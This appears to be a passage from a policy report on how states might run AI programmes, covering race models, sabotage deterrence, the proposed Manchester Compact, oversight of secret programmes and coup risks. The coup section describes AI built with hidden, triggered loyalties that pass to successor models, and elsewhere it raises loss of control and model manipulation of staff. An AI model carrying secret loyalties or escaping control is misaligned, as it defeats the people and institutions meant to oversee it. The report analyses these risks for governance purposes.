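5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

Enmity, *e*, is 0 when a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 when it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose the same *s*, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

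εes/µ = ε/2, so s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.

When µ is 1 and the two states expect to share the benefits, so that a rival's success is worth half as much as their own, *e* is 0.5 and both choose complete safety. If both want dominance, with µ and their skill unchanged, neither values the other's success, so *e* is 1. Both then choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

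The result looks less tidy once the teams have some information. These are the chances of disaster for two teams, again with µ at 1:

| What each team knows | Shared benefit (e = 0.5) | Dominance (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to the first row, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 know a lot about their own progress, so the middle row is probably more realistic. In that row, changing the goal from shared benefit to dominance adds 11 percentage points to an already very high risk.

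The model can also support the case for a national project. With five teams and no information, the safety level is µ/(5*e*). Five laboratories with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster, while two national projects with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance. Merging laboratories can therefore reduce the danger even if it makes the remaining teams more hostile. The danger would be lower still if the two national projects shared the benefits.

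One state might also choose shared benefit while its rival wants dominance. The paper gives both teams the same enmity, but its method also works when their enmity differs. If enmity (*e*) is 0.5 for the first team and 1 for the second, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, they choose safety levels of about 0.78 and 0.68, and the chance of disaster is 28%. So one government's choice changes the risk by itself. But the friendlier team wins only 40% of the races, and it might not stay friendly towards a rival that meant to dominate it.

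These percentages depend on the assumption that carelessness makes a team much faster. If µ is 2, skill counts for more, and two teams that know nothing about each other's capability choose complete safety even at an enmity of 1. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, which suits a contest for dominance much better than an economic one, where the second company to sell a good medical model can still make money. The teams choose only once, and they can't negotiate, inspect each other or attack. But whatever the numbers, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in any of the paper's three versions of the model.

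### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might attack. They grant the two beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive, namely that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then ask what a rival with the same beliefs would do.

It would have good reason to stop the leader by force, perhaps with a limited attack on data centres or chip factories that it hoped would not start a nuclear war. If it could steal the leader's work instead, it would keep pace, and the leader would have gained little by racing. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this choice between theft and attack, and doubt all of them:

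- The rival might not realise what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and the leader has no need to race either.
- The leader might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project of this size.
- The rival might expect to win. But that implies a very close race, with no time left over for safety.

American advocates of military dominance have stated that aim publicly. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry.

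If the same beliefs are right, losing control of the AI is both more serious and more likely. A system that can defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. To gain such an advantage before others caught up, the system would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the state did keep control, a few people would command a force that nobody else in the country could resist, which could make a coup easy even if the project was meant to protect democracy.

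Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should hold back if *p* is greater than one ninth, so even weak inspections might provide enough assurance for restraint.

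Much of this conclusion depends on valuing racing alone at 2. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence and escape attack would value it much more highly. At 8, the government would hold back only if it were more than one third sure that its rival would too. Above 10, it would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. A government that wants to dominate the world, and doesn't just fear domination, may well value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman assume instead that states put survival first.

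Another of their examples shows what an agreement would need to achieve. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States refrains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would then build, but if inspections cut the 20% to 5%, it would refrain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to make a similar case, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

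### If the advantage is smaller or slower

The argument is much weaker against a state that wants only military advantage. Suppose AI makes an army's logistics 20% cheaper each year. Rivals have time to copy the methods and would be foolish to risk a war over that advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this. They think a slow advantage could become decisive only if nobody interfered, and that rivals would see it coming and either catch up or intervene. They also say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

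An advantage can also be sudden and large without threatening nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "subnuclear dominance" and gives the example of a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure without warning. The trap is less convincing here because, although the advantage is still valuable, a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons has less reason to risk a war to prevent it.

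A government that settles for a smaller advantage reduces the risk of war more, and more reliably, than it reduces the other two dangers, loss of control and repression at home. An AI that can switch off a country's power stations could do great harm if its developers lost control of it, even if it could never sink a submarine fleet. And a ruler needs far less power to watch and arrest opponents than to beat a foreign army.

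### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace, because no state would bid for dominance if it expected its rivals to disable the project. They argue that states already live under this condition, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, and finally fire missiles. The proposal would still allow ordinary competition, and it encourages governments to build AI-enabled weapons and make their own chips.

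For rivals to counter a bid for military dominance with sabotage, they must see the bid in time, the sabotage must work faster than the project does, and both sides must stop short of war.

On visibility, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in a phone or messaging program. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it was following the rules. But the strongest models may be ones that outsiders have never tested, as Anthropic's three unreleased models show. A state that improved its security to keep out thieves would also stop a rival from seeing enough to reassure itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams tend to take greater risks when they know more about each other's progress.

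How much an attack slows a programme depends on what it destroys. Above-ground data centres can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground ones would take three to five times as long to build. But a project that loses its data centre still has its methods, and perhaps a copy of the weights elsewhere. If automated AI research compressed years of progress into months, rivals might be warned too late to respond.

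Restraint is the hardest condition for mutual sabotage to meet. A state has to attack first, relying on its own reading of uncertain evidence, and the other side has to accept the damage, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making this safer by agreeing in advance which response follows which act, and by putting data centres far from cities. Rivals could still target a science programme by mistake if it used automated research on a large scale.

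The historical evidence is also mixed on the claim that states will act to stop a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. David Abecassis of MIRI argues, in a reply cited by Rendall and colleagues, that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. The threat probably makes an open bid for dominance less attractive, but a government would be unwise to rely on the threat in a crisis.

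### What players do in race games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies while the technology grows more powerful. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how players tended to behave in 43 games run over four years. According to Katzke and Futerman, states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that a trailing state could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence, and would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty already protected its autonomy. International agreements also came up repeatedly, along with doubts about whether they would hold.

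Such games can't show how likely a war is. The designers decide how fast AI improves and what it can do, and players don't face the real consequences of ordering a missile strike. If the rules make the first transformative AI decisive, players who are behind will be desperate, so 43 games with similar rules are much weaker evidence than 43 real crises would be. The games are more useful for finding moves that a planner has overlooked. For example, they suggest that a leader should settle what it will promise its rivals before it has a system ready to deploy, because waiting until then may be too late to prevent an attack.

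### Would rivals race anyway?

Advocates of dominance reply that if China will build the strongest AI it can whatever Washington declares, an American science programme would only give it a head start. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*), said of calls for a slowdown that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This attitude predates the present administration. In May 2023 the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered proposals for a six-month pause with "No" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

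Some rivals have goals that are incompatible with a state's own, and reassurance won't remove that conflict. Between the world wars, Britain and France took care not to provoke Germany, and Hitler used the time to rearm. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise that Jervis himself later argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. Even a peaceful government can't bind its successors, so an honest promise today may not hold in ten years.

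But the word "unilateral" leaves out the most important alternative, which is for both countries to stop together under inspection. Stanley's remark is a good answer to anyone who wants the United States to stop alone, but it doesn't address this proposal. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 with a similar omission. It considered what would happen if only Britain, only Russia, or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

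Even if a rival is determined to race, a government still has to decide what to race for. Pursuing dominance is justified only if better defences won't be enough.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is offering to broker an agreement. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global deal on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham named the proposed deal the Manchester Compact and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

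1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The proposal sets no limit on military programmes. A state could satisfy the first guardrail with an AI that obeyed its generals and disarmed a neighbour. A state seeking dominance would find openness and independent checks harder to accept, because rivals could learn something about its progress from both. The fourth guardrail comes closest to setting a goal, but it leaves unclear whether a foreign army counts as a bad actor.

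The Compact could help even rivals who remain hostile. In the race model with two teams, no information and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10% if both teams accept a minimum safety level of 0.9. Each team still has an even chance of winning. The rivals don't have to trust each other's intentions, but each has to be sure that the other is keeping to the minimum.

That requires the states in the race to take part and a way to measure safety. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Measuring safety may be even harder. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,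 calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. An inspector could use them to check whether a laboratory had run the agreed tests, but not yet to certify that its AI was 90% safe.

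## Who should run the programme, and who can check it?

An inspector can find out whether a laboratory ran the agreed tests only if its leaders allow the visit and its staff answer truthfully. Both depend on who runs the programme. A government could run it through a defence or intelligence chain of command, as the United States did when it put its director of national intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. It could also set up a civilian science agency, or leave the work to a company whose board answers to the state only through a contract.

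| Who runs it | Speed | Candour about danger | Willingness to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence or intelligence command | High once leaders have chosen a goal, because they can take land, jump queues and give orders | Staff can report technical faults, but those who doubt the goal itself have few people to tell | Low while leaders believe in the threat, though a single order can stop everything |
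| Civilian science agency | Lower, because of open bidding, peer review and annual budgets | Better, because scientists publish and criticise one another, though managers protect the agency's reputation | Higher, unless the agency has a deadline |
| Company board under contract | High where there is money to be made | Uneven: staff can resign and talk, but bad news frightens investors and customers | Depends on competitors and on the main customer |

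Competition makes it hard for a company to stop development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing without having to account for domestic competitors, though it would still have foreign ones. A company's board may also be unable to use its legal authority in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

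### A general in command, a physicist in the laboratory

In September 1942 the US Army gave the Manhattan Project to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. Within days he had approved the purchase of land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and obtained the right to claim top priority for scarce materials. Army general Jake Kwon and scholar Benjamin Jensen write in CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* that the army under Groves set up entire cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in less than two years. Groves also saved time by building before the scientists were ready, starting work on one huge uranium plant when nobody could yet make the porous barriers it needed.

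Groves chose J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, overruling security officers who distrusted Oppenheimer's communist friends. The army wanted the scientists to become officers, but gave way when the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that research needed more freedom than a military hierarchy allowed. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract, so civilians managed the central research of a military programme.

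The scientists were candid about technical dangers. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it almost certainly couldn't. People who questioned the purpose of the work had less success. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, and officials made him promise not to tell his colleagues why. Groves held Szilard's petition until 1 August 1945, and President Truman probably never saw it.

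Outsiders could do even less. In 1943, when Truman was a senator investigating waste in war spending, the secretary of war asked him to stop looking into the plant at Hanford, and he agreed. He received a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

Kwon and Jensen want the army to help build and guard AI data centres, much as it built and guarded the secret cities of the Manhattan Project, the part of the job Groves did best. They also point out that AI depends more on a network of firms than on secluded laboratories, so someone in Groves's role today would command less of the work. The case for using army engineers leaves open who should decide whether to continue the programme once the original threat has gone.

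### Civilian control of the bomb

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, to put atomic energy under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator. The bill allowed serving officers to hold these posts and set long prison sentences for breaking its secrecy rules. May's committee planned only one day of hearings. Oppenheimer supported the bill, but many younger Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it because they feared that the army would stay in control and that secrecy would severely hinder research. Truman eventually withdrew his support.

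A rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. It created an Atomic Energy Commission with five full-time civilian members, whom the Senate had to confirm. A committee of officers advised on military matters and could take disagreements to a higher level. Congress also set up its own joint committee, which had a right to full and current information. But the scientists lost the argument over secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke during the debate, and the final Act allowed the death penalty for the worst breaches.

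Civilians then spent much of their time making bombs, and by 1953 the United States had more than 1,000. But the commission gave dissenters a formal hearing. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Truman overruled them in January 1950. In 1954 the commission refused to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

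The choice between the two bills therefore affected the goal less than supporters hoped. A civilian body whose main customer is the armed forces will mostly do military work. Its advantage is that objections and the reasons for them reach the president before the decision.

### NASA and the spy satellites

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the armed services competed to run the American space effort, and President Eisenhower at first leaned towards giving it to the Defense Department. His science adviser, James Killian, argued for a civilian agency. The Space Act of July 1958 created NASA for civilian work and left weapons and other defence activities with the Defense Department. The president settled disputes about which agency should do what. NASA had to share its results as widely as practicable.

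This division let each side work under rules that suited it. Reporters watched NASA launch its astronauts, while the secret CORONA programme failed about a dozen times before one of its satellites returned film from orbit in August 1960. Such photographs later showed that the missile gap did not exist. A government can therefore run an open programme and still keep its military secrets.

The two sides weren't fully separate, though. NASA's first astronauts flew on modified military missiles. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, NASA issued a cover story that a weather research aircraft had gone missing. Moscow then revealed that it had captured the pilot alive. A civilian AI agency that worked closely with intelligence services could also be asked to use its reputation to conceal their work.

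Civilian managers can ignore warnings too. In January 1986 NASA launched the shuttle *Challenger* although engineers at a contractor had warned that cold weather might make the booster seals fail. The seals failed, and all seven people on board died. A presidential commission publicly questioned those responsible, and NASA flew no shuttles for more than two and a half years. Outsiders could find out why the agency had been unwilling to delay the launch and make it change.

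AI is harder to divide between civilian and military agencies than space, because a hospital and an air force may want the same model. A government that copied the 1958 arrangement would have to give the civilian agency its own computing power and the right to publish. If the agency needed the military's computers and its permission to publish, it would have little real independence.

### What secrecy hides

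The *Challenger* inquiry worked because investigators could get the documents, understand the fault and explain it to the public. A secret AI programme makes all three harder. Ashley Deeks (2025), a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes two layers of concealment in *The Double Black Box*. Classification hides what officials are doing, and the AI itself is opaque, so even an investigator with a security clearance may be unable to tell why a system acted as it did.

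In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) explains how this weakens the usual checks. Government lawyers have to judge whether an operation is legal, but may not be able to trace the data behind it, especially if a contractor trained the model. Legislators may not know how much a weapon did on its own, whether it caused civilian deaths, or whether AI wrote an important intelligence report, and without that information they don't know which incidents to investigate. Inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, face the same problems. Courts can rule only if somebody knows enough to bring a case.

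A military goal makes this worse, because it gives officials a reason to classify more of the work. It can also make legislators less willing to ask questions. Deeks observes that both main American parties see AI as essential to winning a new cold war with China. The press and public can still influence a plan when they learn of it, and Deeks describes two cases in which public opposition made agencies change course.

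Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and ban AI from nuclear command. The executive would have to report certain uses to Congress, as it already does for covert action, and a joint committee would specialise in AI. Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, supports reporting but doubts that the covert-action model fits AI. Officials can notify Congress of a covert operation because it is a distinct event, but an AI system may run continuously and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents must be reported, and hire people who can understand the reports.

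Patel also argues that the government could publish more than it does. At Congress's insistence, it now releases edited versions of important rulings by the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. The public has learned from them how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies broke the rules. A government could likewise release edited versions of its lists of high-risk AI systems, which would reveal little about a model's weights or a battle plan.

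Deeks also considers whether technology companies could act as a check. Patel thought this unlikely in July 2025 because AI companies were eager to sell to security agencies and often warned against regulation. Within months, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the idea.

### When a supplier refuses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the military's terms of use permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of preventing a forbidden use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

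In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

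The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. In a memo, Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and complained of its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

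Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which the press linked to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. The question also worried Michael, who thought it raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

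Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. The government then removed its labels and allowed employees and contractors to use Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

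On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found no good evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company can't reach a model once the military has installed it, the Pentagon tests each new version, and the Pentagon had itself granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose these penalties.

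The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The court therefore treated Anthropic's good intentions as irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude each time it trains a new version and that the military can't keep using old versions. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its political views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was meant for deliberate subversion, and she warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

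On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing. For now the California ruling has struck down one designation and the other remains in force.

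The Pentagon makes a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and that a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission in battle. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them for an exception to either ban. But the department could have avoided this problem by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

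At the May hearing in the case, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Deeks sees that opacity as a reason to oversee the executive more closely, but Rao and her colleague Gregory Katsas took it as a reason to accept the executive's judgement about a supplier. A company is a weak check on the military if it can't see how its model is used and may lose other customers by objecting. Congress would be better placed to set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because a law would bind every supplier as well as the department.

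### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

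The US military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the conflict and says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Press accounts citing American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In June Amodei said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. This fits the finding in the California case that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts.

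It is therefore unclear whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, failed to flag it, or had nothing to do with the choice, and how carefully anyone checked. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which suggests haste, but many teams can check targets at the same time. An outdated database could have caused the same mistake without any AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

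Anthropic's two restrictions would probably not have prevented the strike. If a person approved the target, the strike was not autonomous warfare in the sense the company had tried to forbid. Legislators who want to know what went wrong need to see the targeting records and find out how old the intelligence was and how long each reviewer spent. Only the department, which is itself under suspicion, can supply this information.

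### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features, based partly on interviews with experts, meant to build checks into a centralised American AGI project from the start. Classifying the project would weaken some of them more than others.

| Feature | How it works | Could it work inside a classified programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report dangerous capabilities quickly to leaders | Mostly; Congress would have to strengthen protection for whistleblowers |
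| Pause protocols | Staff or the president can halt a training run | Yes, though someone independent should judge whether to restart |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or block major training runs and uses | Only if Congress gives the board legal power and members from outside |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the risk of catastrophe | Partly; auditors need a route to Congress |
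| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises | Yes, except for plans to stop a coup by the leaders |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with a treaty | No; foreign governments have to trust the methods |
| Automated research plan | The project limits how much AI systems may do and how far they may speed up research | Yes, if the board can enforce the limits |

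Secret organisations can pass on urgent news quickly. In 1959 the American government set up CRITIC, a system to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, average delivery time fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting it for warnings about AI. Staff would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. She also suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel from outside a worker's chain of command reviews technical objections. A representative could argue the case so that the worker stays anonymous.

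The pause protocol borrows from Toyota, where anyone on the production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. A junior researcher could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would avoid contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer halts would need approval from more senior people. A saboteur could abuse this power to cause a delay, but only a short one.

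Restarting is the harder part. Before each major stage, the developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to proceed, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more capable than those of 2025, and concludes that long pauses would probably be necessary. Such pauses would suit a science programme far better than one trying to stay ahead of a rival.

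The board matters most, since several other features depend on it. In 1945 a civilian Interim Committee advised Truman on the bomb, but its four scientific advisers were not full members and nobody had to follow their advice. A stronger precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three from one party. It has access to secret sites, so secrecy doesn't rule out independent experts. But the Department of Energy must only answer the board's recommendations and may reject them, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse wants her board to have a veto.

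She would keep the analysts who track China apart from the people building AGI, because the builders could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The missile gap shows why that is sensible. A defence ministry could still pressure both groups, so the analysts would do better to report to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the race.

Verification needs the most openness, because a method that one side developed in secret would give the other little reassurance. Hastings-Woodhouse would place verification outside the main project, perhaps at Sandia, a national laboratory that already works on treaty monitoring, and invite other countries to take part. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals in 1988 when they jointly tested ways to measure each other's nuclear explosions.

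Her limit on automated research addresses a staffing problem. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review each month's work. A hard limit on the speed-up would keep the work slow enough for people to review. But speed is what makes automated research attractive to the leaders of a dominance programme, so they would be tempted to raise the limit whenever a rival seemed close.

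### When the leaders are the danger

Most of these features assume that the people at the top want to obey the law. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what happens if they don't. They argue that dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could replace these people would remove this check on dictators' power. Their argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

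The paper identifies three routes to a coup:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state might demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers might never specify what the robots should do if an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project could have today's systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on until the armed forces were using it.
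- **Exclusive access.** A few officials could keep the best model to themselves and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political takeover.

Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. Researchers have already made models that behave normally until a trigger reveals a hidden goal, so secret loyalty is technically possible. But getting a disloyal system through years of military testing would be much harder than demonstrating one in a laboratory.

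A programme for military dominance makes all three routes easier because it puts AI into the armed forces, gives a small group the best models and gives officials a reason to hide both from outsiders. A scientific programme that shares its models with universities gives rivals for power the same tools, though a government could still use loyal AI for surveillance and propaganda.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to follow the law, let several independent groups search it for hidden loyalties, and share powerful models with more than one institution. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person can direct enough of it to seize power. A determined president could dismantle many of these protections, but would have to do so in view of people who could still resist. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* warns that someone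 who relies on AI to seize power may later lose control of the AI, since few loyal people would be left to restrain it.

### One project or several

The danger of a coup is the main argument against merging a country's AI companies into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Davidson and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2024) weighs this danger against the effects of merging on racing and security.

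As in the race model, a merger could reduce the pressure to neglect safety. A single project would also be easier to pause, and the government could concentrate its guards and counter-intelligence officers on it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is right, it strengthens Aschenbrenner's case for state protection.

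The state could give several companies the same security help it would give a merged project. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect, though not necessarily fewer components, because it might be much larger than any existing company. It might also alarm China into attacking earlier or racing harder. Poor management would do more harm, because there would be no other American developer to take over.

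Competition between projects makes a coup less likely only if enough attempts are defeated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project's leaders have a 5% chance of trying to seize power, and that nobody could stop the leaders of a single project. One project then carries a 5% risk of a coup. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one group tries is about 14%. Three projects are safer than one only if the other projects, or institutions with access to their models, defeat about two thirds of the attempts. They might well do so if their models are equally good. If one project is far ahead, the other two offer little protection, and the country still faces most of the danger of a single project.

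Davidson and Hadshar tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. Their conclusion is weaker for someone who thinks losing control of AI is much more likely than a human coup, since that person will care more about having fewer competitors and an easier pause. For a scientific or economic programme, the case for merging is weak either way, because separate laboratories can check each other's results and competition between suppliers keeps prices down.

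A dominance programme has the strongest reasons to merge the AI companies, because merging would help keep the work secret and put all the research chips in one place. It is also the most dangerous kind of programme if its leaders turn against the constitution. A government that merged the companies anyway could no longer buy military AI from several independent suppliers. It would have to give Congress, the courts and the auditors access to models as capable as those its own leaders use.

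## How much secrecy does each goal need?

Congress, the courts and auditors can check a programme only if it lets them see its work, and every outsider who sees that work could leak it. How much a leak would matter depends on what gets out. A programme may want to hide its model weights, its research methods, its progress or its intentions, and it can guard one of these while publishing another. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic revealed its progress while keeping the weights private: it disclosed an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model, and said it didn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

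| What a programme may hide | Military dominance | Science | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hide | Guard if a thief could do serious harm with them; otherwise share | Usually guard, because customers pay for access |
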